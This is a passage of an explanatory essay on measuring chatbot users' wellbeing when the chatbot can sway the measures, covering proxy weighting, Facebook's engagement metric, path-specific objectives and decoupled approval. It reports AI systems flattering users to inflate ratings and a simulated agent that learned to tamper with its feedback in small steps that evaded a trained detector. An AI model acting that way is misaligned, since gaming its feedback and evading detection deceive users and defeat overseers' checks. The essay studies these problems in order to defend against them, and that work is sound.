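People's answers can depend on the form of the question, even on simple matters. In their earlier study, Zhang and colleagues asked Character.AI users to pick their main reason for using chatbots, and 11.8% chose companionship. When the same people described their relationship with the chatbots in their own words, 51.0% used words like "friend" or "partner". Among the 237 who shared their chats, 92.9% had at least one conversation that the researchers' classifier labeled as companionship. These figures are compatible,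 since someone may have a chatbot friend and still use chatbots mainly for fun, but a report that quoted only one of them would mislead readers.

The best response to the objection is usually to ask the user again under better conditions. An assessor can ask later, in private, and about things the user had named as important before starting to use the chatbot. If the user's considered answer still conflicts with a friend's report, no perfect measure can settle which is right, though the user probably knows more than the friend about something as private as loneliness.

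### Faithfulness, robustness and noise

Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, study a similar problem in recommender systems. A social media platform ranks posts by predicting how a user will respond to each one, for instance by clicking, liking or sharing, and adding up the predictions with a weight on each behaviour. The paper describes behaviours by three properties:

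- **Value-faithfulness** is how much more likely the behaviour is with an item that the user values highly than with one they value less. Value here means how the user would judge the item on reflection.
- **Strategy-robustness** is how costly it is for the people who produce the items to increase the behaviour without making the item better.
- **Noisiness** is the variance of the platform's predictions of the behaviour.

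In the model, two producers compete for one user's attention, and the user benefits if the platform ranks the more valuable item first. The best weights for the user are

w ∝ Σ⁻¹VF

Here VF lists the value-faithfulness of each behaviour and Σ holds their variances. Since the errors in this model are independent, each behaviour's weight is its value-faithfulness divided by its variance. This is because a behaviour's signal grows in proportion to its weight, while its noise variance grows with the square of the weight. At the best weights, a little more weight on any behaviour adds the same signal for each unit of added noise.

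Suppose likes have a value-faithfulness of 0.6 and a variance of 4, while clicks have a value-faithfulness of 0.3 and a variance of 1. The formula gives likes a weight of 0.6/4 = 0.15 and clicks 0.3/1 = 0.30, so clicks get twice the weight although they are half as faithful. Using either behaviour alone would put the better item first about 58% of the time. Weighting the two by faithfulness alone raises this to 60%, and using the formula's weights raises it to 62%.

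Milli and colleagues tried the formula on a dataset of links shared on Facebook. It produced more value for users than weighting by faithfulness alone, and more than Facebook's own weights, which had counted every emoji reaction five times as much as a like. The researchers had no independent record of what users valued, so they assumed that a "love" reaction indicated value and judged other reactions by their correlation with it. The formula also reduced misinformation and favoured better sources, and these results are more persuasive because nobody had built either into the weights.

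The formula omits robustness because the producers' efforts to manipulate the measures cancel out. Each producer adds effort until a little more would not be worth the improved chance of ranking first. A small change in the gap between the two scores matters equally to both producers, and effort is equally burdensome to both, so they make the same effort. If each adds 0.2 to its score, the gap and the ranking stay the same. Robust measures would spare the producers this wasted effort, but the manipulation leaves the user no worse off.

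This argument rarely applies to a wellbeing figure, because different versions of a chatbot usually inflate it by different amounts, and it isn't inflated at all for people who use no chatbot. Milli and colleagues also point out that their result would not hold if effort improved the items, as training on ratings sometimes improves a chatbot's answers. An assessor therefore still has to consider robustness when setting the weights.

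They consider robustness perhaps the hardest of the three properties to estimate, because it requires anticipating how producers will adapt. They suggest interviewing the producers, but a chatbot developer can do better by training a copy of the model on the measure.

### A worked case

Suppose an assessor compares a new version of a chatbot with the old one. The numbers in this example are invented. Each reading is the difference in measured wellbeing between the new version's users and the old version's, in standard deviations. The standard error describes the noise in that reading. Plausible direct influence is roughly how much of the difference the chatbot could have produced without changing anyone's wellbeing.

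| Measure | Reading | Standard error | Plausible direct influence | Weight by noise alone | Weight by noise and influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs ratings | +0.30 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 89% | 3% |
| Delayed outside survey | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 10% | 73% |
| Friends' reports | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 1% | 24% |

The assessor first had to convert each measure into units of wellbeing. If ratings rise by half an SD for every SD of wellbeing, then a rise of 0.15 SD in ratings becomes a reading of +0.30 SD of wellbeing, and the noise and direct influence double too. The conversion accounts for value-faithfulness, because a measure that responds weakly to wellbeing ends up with larger errors.

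After the conversion, the formula from Milli and colleagues reduces to a weight of 1/noise² for each measure. Thumbs ratings get 1/0.01² = 10,000, the survey about 1,111 and friends' reports 100. The combined estimate is +0.27 ± 0.01, which makes the improvement look certain, but the estimate comes almost entirely from the ratings because there are so many of them.

The assessor doesn't know how much direct influence there really was, so it makes sense to treat it as a second source of error and use

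weight = 1/(noise² + influence²)

The weights are now about 11 for the ratings, 294 for the survey and 96 for the friends. The combined estimate is

(11 × 0.30 + 294 × 0.00 + 96 × (−0.05)) / 401 ≈ 0.00

with an uncertainty of 1/√401 ≈ 0.05. The new version may have improved or harmed wellbeing by up to about 0.10, and the assessor can't tell which. The ratings still count for something, as Frankel and Kartik's model would recommend, but not for much.

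Ten times as many thumbs ratings would reduce their standard error from 0.01 to about 0.003. If the assessor considers only noise, the estimate becomes +0.30 ± 0.003, even more certain than before. If the assessor includes direct influence, the weight on the ratings rises only from 11.10 to 11.11, and the estimate remains 0.00 ± 0.05. Ten times as many survey answers would reduce the estimate's uncertainty only to about 0.045, because the survey's direct influence is already larger than its noise. Ten times as many friends' reports would reduce it to about 0.03. The friends' reports are the most worth extending here because, although they are the noisiest measure, they have almost no other source of error.

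In *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, Chou (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about product tests at Netflix. The company can measure its goal, subscriber retention, directly, but most changes affect retention too little to detect, so it also uses more sensitive proxies. Chou derives a formula for the best way to combine them. A larger experiment reduces the noise in measured retention but doesn't make the proxy match retention any better, so weight should move from the proxy to retention as the experiment grows. With the settings of Chou's simulation, the formula's weight on the proxy falls from about 0.93 with 1,000 people per group to about 0.11 with 20,000. Chou uses past experiments to estimate how well the proxy matches the goal, which would be risky for a measure that an AI system has since learned to exploit in training.

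### Where the influence figures come from

The assessor can estimate how much the system can influence thumbs ratings by running a randomised experiment on flattery or by training a copy of the system on the ratings. Negative controls give a rough estimate for the delayed survey. The estimate for friends' reports will be largely a guess, though the assessor can ask friends how much of what they reported they saw themselves.

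These figures will be imprecise, so it helps to check how much the estimate depends on them. If the plausible direct influence on the ratings is 0.10 instead of 0.30, the estimate becomes +0.05 ± 0.05. If it is 0.60, the estimate is −0.01 ± 0.05. None of these estimates would justify announcing an improvement, and all are far below +0.27. An assessor who can't defend any one figure can publish the results for several, so that readers can see how small the direct influence would have to be for the estimate to show an improvement.

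### When one flattered user affects two measures

The calculation so far assumes that direct influence on one measure is unrelated to direct influence on another. This is doubtful, because the same beliefs can affect a user's ratings, their survey answers and what they tell their friends.

Suppose that flattery adds six times as much to ratings as to survey answers, in line with the figures of 0.30 and 0.05. If flattery explains the whole 0.30 gap between the ratings and the survey, it added 0.36 to the ratings and 0.06 to the survey. The true difference in wellbeing is then 0.00 − 0.06 = −0.06, a small decline that flattery hid in the survey result. This is close to what the friends reported.

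The formula Σ⁻¹VF can handle this if Σ also includes the covariance between the two errors, which Milli and colleagues set to zero. The estimate is then −0.05 ± 0.03. The ratings get a negative weight because unusually high ratings are now evidence of flattery, which is a reason to adjust the survey result downward. In practice nobody would know the ratio so exactly. If the two influences have a correlation of 0.5, the estimate is −0.02 ± 0.05.

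Ignoring shared influence is most dangerous when the measures agree. For example, five in-app measures might each show an improvement of 0.10, with a plausible direct influence of 0.10 and very little noise. Treating the influences as independent gives +0.10 ± 0.045, which is more than two standard errors above zero. But if the same flattery raises all five together, the uncertainty is still 0.10, the same as for a single measure. The measures that favoured HH before its release had this weakness.

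An assessor can reduce the problem by choosing measures whose channels have little in common. Adding recorded sleep to a satisfaction survey will usually help more than adding a second satisfaction survey, even if the sleep data are noisier and cover less of what matters.

### Good readings and bad readings

The worked case treated direct influence as equally likely to raise or lower a reading, but training on a measure makes upward influence much more likely. If direct influence can only raise a reading, by anywhere from zero to the plausible figure, the same data give an estimate of −0.01 ± 0.03. The overall estimate changes little, but a bad reading on a single measure now deserves more trust than a good one.

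Leaving noise aside, suppose the new version's flattery adds between 0 and 0.30 to its thumbs ratings. If the ratings rise by 0.30, the true difference in wellbeing is between 0 and +0.30, so there may have been no improvement at all. If the ratings fall by 0.10 despite any flattery, the true difference is between −0.40 and −0.10, so users are worse off.

A good reading can be convincing if it is larger than direct influence could explain. With the same limits, a reading of +0.50 would imply a real improvement of at least 0.20. But the upper limit is much less certain than the lower one, because the chatbot may learn new ways of raising the score during training. A good reading is weaker evidence of improvement, and a bad reading is more worrying, when the chatbot has become better at influencing the measure.

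Measures that the AI system can easily influence are still useful as early warnings. Ratings arrive within hours, whereas a survey may take a month and friends' reports longer. If ratings drop after an update, the developer has good reason to pause the update and investigate before slower measures are available. A rise in ratings would not be a good enough reason to skip the survey.

The argument holds only if the new version pushes ratings up at least as much as the old one does. If a developer removes flattery from a chatbot, ratings may fall while users become better off, as one would expect if the change succeeded. The same may happen when a new version is more willing to correct users' mistakes or refuse harmful requests. In these cases, a rise in ratings is more informative than a fall. An assessor should therefore check which version flatters more before interpreting a change in ratings.

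## Keeping a measure independent once it is in use

The weights in the worked case depend on how much the chatbot can influence each measure, and that can change within months. A developer may start training on a survey, or release a model with better memory of its users. The friends and clinicians who supply the outside evidence may start using the chatbot themselves. In each case the measure becomes less independent of the chatbot, even if its wording stays the same.

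### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg changed the goal of Facebook's product teams from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). Jonathan Stray reconstructs the reasoning in Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*. Research had suggested that interacting with friends online was better for wellbeing than scrolling passively, so Facebook used meaningful interactions as a proxy for wellbeing. It asked a panel of thousands of users what they had found meaningful, trained a model to predict such interactions, and ranked posts partly by the predictions.

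Internal documents show how Facebook built its scale in little more than a month. According to Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, the company surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also predicted how many more posts people would write, using experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments. The scale's points therefore partly reflected what kept people posting, which may differ from what they found meaningful.

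| Interaction | Points in early 2018 |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment counted as significant if it contained about five different words, so a short insult could earn as many points as 30 likes. Many users in the surveys cared little about having their posts reshared, yet a reshare with a few words added also earned 30 points.

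*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes what followed. The decline in comments slowed, and the number of daily users mostly improved. But when the company repeatedly surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many felt that their feeds had got worse. Publishers and political parties had found that outrage brought comments. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative. In 2020, staff proposed reducing false and divisive content by removing a boost for posts likely to travel through long chains of reshares. Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but, according to an internal memo, would not launch it if it materially reduced the interactions score, which was a proxy for wellbeing.

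The change also had benefits, since users found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. A spokeswoman told Metz that Facebook had tested several versions before launch and kept revising the formula. Facebook cut the "angry" reaction to 1.5 points and later planned to cut it to zero. Some of the critics, such as the publisher BuzzFeed, had their own traffic to protect. As Partnership on AI points out in its post, Facebook published no evaluation of the effect on wellbeing. The episode therefore shows that the score could rise while many users' opinion of their feeds fell, but it can't establish that users were worse off.

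### When the system or its surroundings change

An AI system can become more able to influence a measure even if nobody changes how the measure is used. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) argue in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* that tampering depends on both ability and incentive, so an incentive that is harmless today may matter in a more capable system. Memory can add to that ability. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of users made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

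Safeguards can also become less effective once an agent trains against them. Uesato and colleagues trained a network to detect tampering by an agent in a simulated world. The detector caught every episode of tampering by an agent that had never trained against it. They then trained another agent with a penalty for being caught. That agent eventually learned to tamper in small steps that often escaped detection, and ended up tampering in 84% of episodes, about as often as agents trained without the detector.

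Outside evidence also changes as more people use AI. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) cites a nationally representative study in which 22.2% of young adults reported using AI for mental health advice. If the share of adults who use a particular chatbot rises from 30% to 50%, the chance that none of three randomly chosen friends uses it falls from 34% to 12.5%. People who use no chatbot also become rarer and probably more unusual, which makes them a worse comparison group each year. Assessors can at least track these changes by recording respondents' and friends' use of AI in every round.

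### Safeguards and their costs

For a measure to stay independent, a developer who promises to keep it out of training also has to keep it out of goals and launch decisions. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. It distinguishes four places where a measure can be used: company-wide goals, team goals over six to twelve months, launch decisions after tests of a week or two, and the weights inside the ranking algorithm. If a team's yearly goal is a higher survey score, the team will look for ways to raise it, even if the model never trains on it. Keeping a measure out of all four also means giving up information that could have improved the product.

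**Random sampling.** A small share of users often accounts for most ratings and clicks. Surveying a random sample of users prevents the system from raising the score just by pleasing the most active ones, though some of those invited will decline. Because few people answer, platforms often use a model to predict everyone else's answers. One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with real answers. Such a model accounts for only about 4% (0.2²) of the variation in those answers, so content can easily score well even if people do not value it.

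**Asking later and elsewhere** removes the influence of passing moods and the chatbot's presence, but it takes time. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality rules. After a month they were more active than other users, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and exceeded that of a comparison group. Both experiments measured use, so they provide little evidence about wellbeing, but they show that a two-week test can give the wrong direction for a long-term effect. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that ranking changes seldom affect wellbeing enough for typical experiments to detect.

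**Collection by an outside body.** An outside body, rather than the developer, can choose the respondents, write the questions and store the answers. The auditor experiment in Gujarat suggests that this works better if the developer can't choose the body or withhold its pay. The body also has to know which version of the chatbot each person used, which means sharing personal data. A developer may also stop cooperating after a bad result.

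Suppose an outside body rotates its survey questions, asking ten each quarter from a pool of 60 without announcing which. The developer can't tune a chatbot to those ten, although it can still tune it to wellbeing surveys in general. Rotation makes scores from different quarters harder to compare, so a few questions have to stay the same. Those questions can also help detect tuning. If answers to them rise by 0.20 standard deviations and answers to new questions on the same subjects rise by 0.05, most of the larger rise is probably specific to wording that the developer has seen.

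**Limits on launch decisions.** A survey can lose independence through repeated selection alone. Suppose a developer tries 20 small changes to a chatbot. None affects wellbeing, but ten directly raise survey scores by 0.02 SD each and ten directly lower them by the same amount. Keeping only the ten that raise scores increases the total by 0.20 SD. If noise in the survey means it shows the correct direction only 60% of the time, the developer will keep about six changes that raise scores and four that lower them, and the total will still rise by about 0.04 SD.

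Statisticians have studied a related problem. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) warns that analysts who keep checking new ideas against the same holdout data can easily end up with ideas that fit only those data. Its algorithm for safer reuse compares each result on the analyst's working data with the result on the holdout. The analyst sees only the working-data result if the two are similar, and a noisy version of the holdout result if they differ. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes that each such disagreement leaks information, and that the number of disagreements the method can handle grows with the square of the holdout's size.

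An outside body could use the same idea and release survey results only when they contradict the developer's own figures. But the algorithm protects against fitting the quirks of one sample, not against flattery. Limiting the survey to perhaps two launch decisions a year would slow this kind of selection further, but the developer would then release most versions without consulting one of its best measures.

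### Path-specific objectives

Another approach is to change what training rewards, so that a system gains nothing from direct influence. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose this for what they call delicate parts of the world, which are hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs might be one. Let Z be the delicate part, a the system's action and R the reward. The two objectives are

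ordinary: average of R(a, Z after a)

path-specific: average of R(a, Z after a default action)

The path-specific version counts the action's effects that don't pass through Z, but it calculates the reward as if Z had developed under the default. This removes the system's incentive to control Z.

In the invented example below, a rating is the average of a reply's usefulness and the user's opinion of the chatbot, which would be 4 after a default reply.

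| Reply | Usefulness | Opinion afterwards | Ordinary reward | Reward with opinion held at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 2 | 8 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Plain advice | 4 | 5 | 4.5 | 4.0 |

Ordinary training favours praise, and path-specific training favours the advice.

The designer has to estimate how Z would have developed by default. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to simulate a trusted policy, which for a chatbot might be an older model that flatters less. Simpler options are to assume that Z follows a rule for how it usually changes, or that it stays at its starting value. They tested all three methods in a simulated recommender system where users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Each method slowed the drift in users' preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and increased training time by less than 15%.

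The drift did not stop, however, because even random recommendations changed what users liked. The method removes the system's incentive to influence people, but the system can still influence them. It is therefore safe only if effects that the system has no incentive to produce are unlikely to be harmful. Farquhar and colleagues call this assumption stability and consider it hard to prove. They also assume that the designer knows the causal graph, can observe at least some of the delicate part, and can simulate what would have happened under the default.

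The need for simulation is a serious problem for wellbeing surveys. In the earlier example of someone deciding whether to leave a job, the user's beliefs affect the survey answer both through what the user does and through how they describe the month. A designer would want to reward only the effect through what the user does. But Farquhar and colleagues cite a theorem that experiments can't identify a path-specific effect if an approved route and a blocked one pass through the same variable and then separate, as they do here at the user's beliefs. The designer would therefore need a model of how people answer surveys, and the AI might learn in training to exploit any mistakes in it.

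### Decoupled approval

Uesato and colleagues instead collect feedback on an action the system does not take. At each step, the system draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, and a supervisor judges the other, called the query. Training then makes the query more or less likely according to the judgment.

Suppose that, on reflection, users would rate a plain reply 4 and a flattering one 3, but that flattery puts them in a mood that adds 2 points to any rating they give.

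| Reply the user has just received | Rating of a plain query | Rating of a flattering query |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4 | 3 |
| Flattering | 6 | 5 |

In ordinary training, users rate the reply they received. The plain reply scores 4 and the flattering one 5, so training favours flattery. With decoupling, users rate both kinds of reply, whichever kind they received. If the system gives each kind half the time, the plain reply averages 5 and the flattering one 4, which restores the true gap of one point.

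The general argument takes one line. Let k be the query, δ(k) the undistorted approval, c the distortion that the action taken causes, and π(k) the probability that the policy chooses k. The average update is

E[(δ(k) + c) ∇log π(k)] = E[δ(k) ∇log π(k)] + E[c] × E[∇log π(k)]

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which to adjust the model to make k more likely. The split is valid because the system draws k independently of the action that causes c. The last factor is zero because probabilities add up to one, so the distortion has no effect on the average update.

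Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples. The positions of movable blocks recorded the feedback each agent received, so an agent could improve its feedback by pushing the blocks.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
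| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from the switch to approval. With approval, the agent receives a rating of each action's overall merits, so it has no reason to work towards later chances to tamper. Decoupling then reduced tampering to the rate of an agent that could not alter its feedback. A trained network supplied the approval, so the experiment does not test how well people could provide it.

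The theory assumes that the supervisor judges actions accurately, including their long-term consequences, and that any distortion affects all queries equally. The second assumption fails if being flattered makes people like flattery more. If a flattering reply added 4 points to later ratings of flattering queries and only 2 to those of plain ones, both would average 5. With any larger effect, flattery would score higher.

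Chatbots raise a further problem, because the judge has to read the reply being judged, and a flattering reply can please the judge even if the system never sends it. Decoupling removes the influence of the reply the system sent, but not of the reply being judged. A hired judge reading a reply addressed to somebody else would be less exposed to this influence. The method also cannot use real outcomes a month later, since nobody experiences the results of a reply that was never sent.

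### Should developers train on long-term outcomes?

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update in 2025, OpenAI said it was revising its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes an optional mode that developers would train and evaluate for long-term wellbeing. The mode would survey willing users days or weeks after a conversation, and developers would use the answers first for evaluation and, "where validated, as training signals".

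They describe several such signals. The ones that take the fewest resources are features of single replies that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty. A developer could also train a model to predict a conversation's eventual outcome from part of it. Comparing whole conversations by how much regret or clarity they led to takes the most resources.

Their best argument is that developers already optimise for immediate approval and engagement, which can shape people's lives over the long run without anyone checking the effects. Their reply to critics who call follow-ups noisy and intrusive is that participation should be voluntary and the data minimal. Liang and colleagues' simulated shop also supports them, since training on judgments made after the purchase improved both satisfaction and the purchases themselves.

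The reason to keep some outcomes out of training is that validation shows how a measure performs before anyone trains on it. Facebook had also surveyed tens of thousands of people to check its weights. Anderson and colleagues suggest using established questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, for evaluation. If a developer later rewards a model for raising scores on that scale, a higher score will be much weaker evidence that the model works. Long-term satisfaction with a chatbot is also a flawed measure because people may stay satisfied for months without benefiting.

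The evidence kept for evaluation has to concern a different outcome from the evidence used in training and come through a different channel. Training on half the users' answers and evaluating on the other half would not be enough, because flattery that improves the answers in one half will probably improve them in the other.

A developer could reasonably train on follow-ups about concrete results, such as whether a product did what the chatbot said it would, and hold out sleep records, friends' reports and general life satisfaction. The drawback is that some chatbots, such as one for insomnia, might help people more if they trained on sleep records. But a developer that trained on every outcome would struggle to tell whether the training had made anyone better off, so it seems worth holding out at least one even in that case.

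### Who runs the study

Van Swearingen and colleagues' study of Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, shows why it matters who collects the evidence. Two of the four authors work for Slingshot, the lead author received a stipend from the company, and the fourth discloses pay or funding from it. The study covered 1,284 new users who answered single-question measures in the app at the start and after four weeks. Average life satisfaction rose from 4.96 to 5.46 out of ten, and sleep quality from 4.38 to 5.02.

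These interests don't make the figures wrong, and Van Swearingen and colleagues acknowledge the main weaknesses. They had no control group, and people who seek help at a low point often improve anyway. The results exclude anyone who left before the second questionnaire. Those who stayed used Ash for a median of about 39 hours over the four weeks, which gave it plenty of time to influence how they described their lives. The researchers also checked for inflated self-perception, one harm that flattery might cause, and found no change.

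The most concrete question was how many of the past seven days people had left home. It showed the smallest improvement in daily functioning, 0.14 SD compared with 0.20 to 0.26 for the others. Direct influence on the vaguer answers could explain this, but so could people having less room to improve, since they already went out nearly five days a week.

Van Swearingen and colleagues suggest, based on their results, that encouraging people to return regularly may help them more than encouraging long conversations. This advice deserves particular caution, partly because the company could profit from it even if it is wrong. The number of active days also explained only about 1% of the remaining variation in each outcome, and people who feel better may be more inclined to keep using the app.

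They also write that purpose-built mental health chatbots train on rewards focused on improving health, so a reader should ask whether those rewards included anything resembling the survey questions. A more independent study would have an outside body invite a random sample of new users, delay access for half of them, follow up with those who quit, and publish whatever it found. Even if the outside body ran only the follow-up survey, that would help, because it could reach people who had deleted the app.

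### When to test again

A test of a measure applies to one system at one time, so the result should include the model's version and the date of the test. Anderson and colleagues recommend repeating the same wellbeing evaluations after every major update. Some other changes also require a new test.

| Sign | What to do |
|---|---|
| The measure becomes a team goal, a launch criterion or a training signal | Compare it with an outside measure before and after the change |
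| The chatbot gains memory or access to users' past scores | Repeat the flattery experiment with the new feature on and off |
| Scores rise on familiar questions but not on new ones | Retire the familiar questions and estimate direct influence again |
| More respondents or friends use AI | Analyse the outside evidence separately for those who do and those who don't |
| Early and late results point in opposite directions | Run the next experiment for longer before trusting early results |

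The earliest sign may be experienced testers raising concerns while the figures look good, because this can happen before launch, as it did with the GPT-4o update. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over such concerns, even when A/B test results are favourable.
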